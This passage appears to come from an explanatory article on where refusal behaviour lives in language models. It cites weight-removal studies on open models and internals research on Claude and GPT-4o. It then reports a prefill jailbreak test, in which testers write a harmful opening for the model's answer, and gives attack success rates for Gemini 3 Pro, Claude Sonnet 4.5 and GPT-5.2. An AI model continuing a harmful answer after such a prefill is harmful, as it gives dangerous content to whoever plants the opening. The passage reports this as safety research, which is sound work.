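Removing weights requires access to them, so the evidence from weights comes almost entirely from open models. The pretraining experiments also used models far smaller than the strongest commercial ones, with much simpler post-training. Developers of closed models have published some research on their internals. Anthropic traced refusals through Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI compared features in GPT-4o before and after narrow training. Those studies examined activations in models that are now old, and didn't measure how many weights refusal depends on.

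Outsiders can still test how commercial models behave, and the comparison of 32 open models by Li and colleagues also covered several commercial ones. When the testers supplied a harmful opening for the model's answer, the attack success rate on one test rose from 1.5% to 75.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It reached only 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2.

These differences may come from the services rather than the models. Claude's service allowed users to write the start of an answer, so its low figure suggests that the model, or something around it, could recover. Other services may treat the same text as an earlier message, which makes the test much easier. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes returned an error from a separate safety system, and those errors are not evidence about the model itself.

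The developers could settle more of this themselves by repeating the comparison that Orgad and colleagues made with OLMo 3, since they have versions of each of their models from before and after every stage of training.
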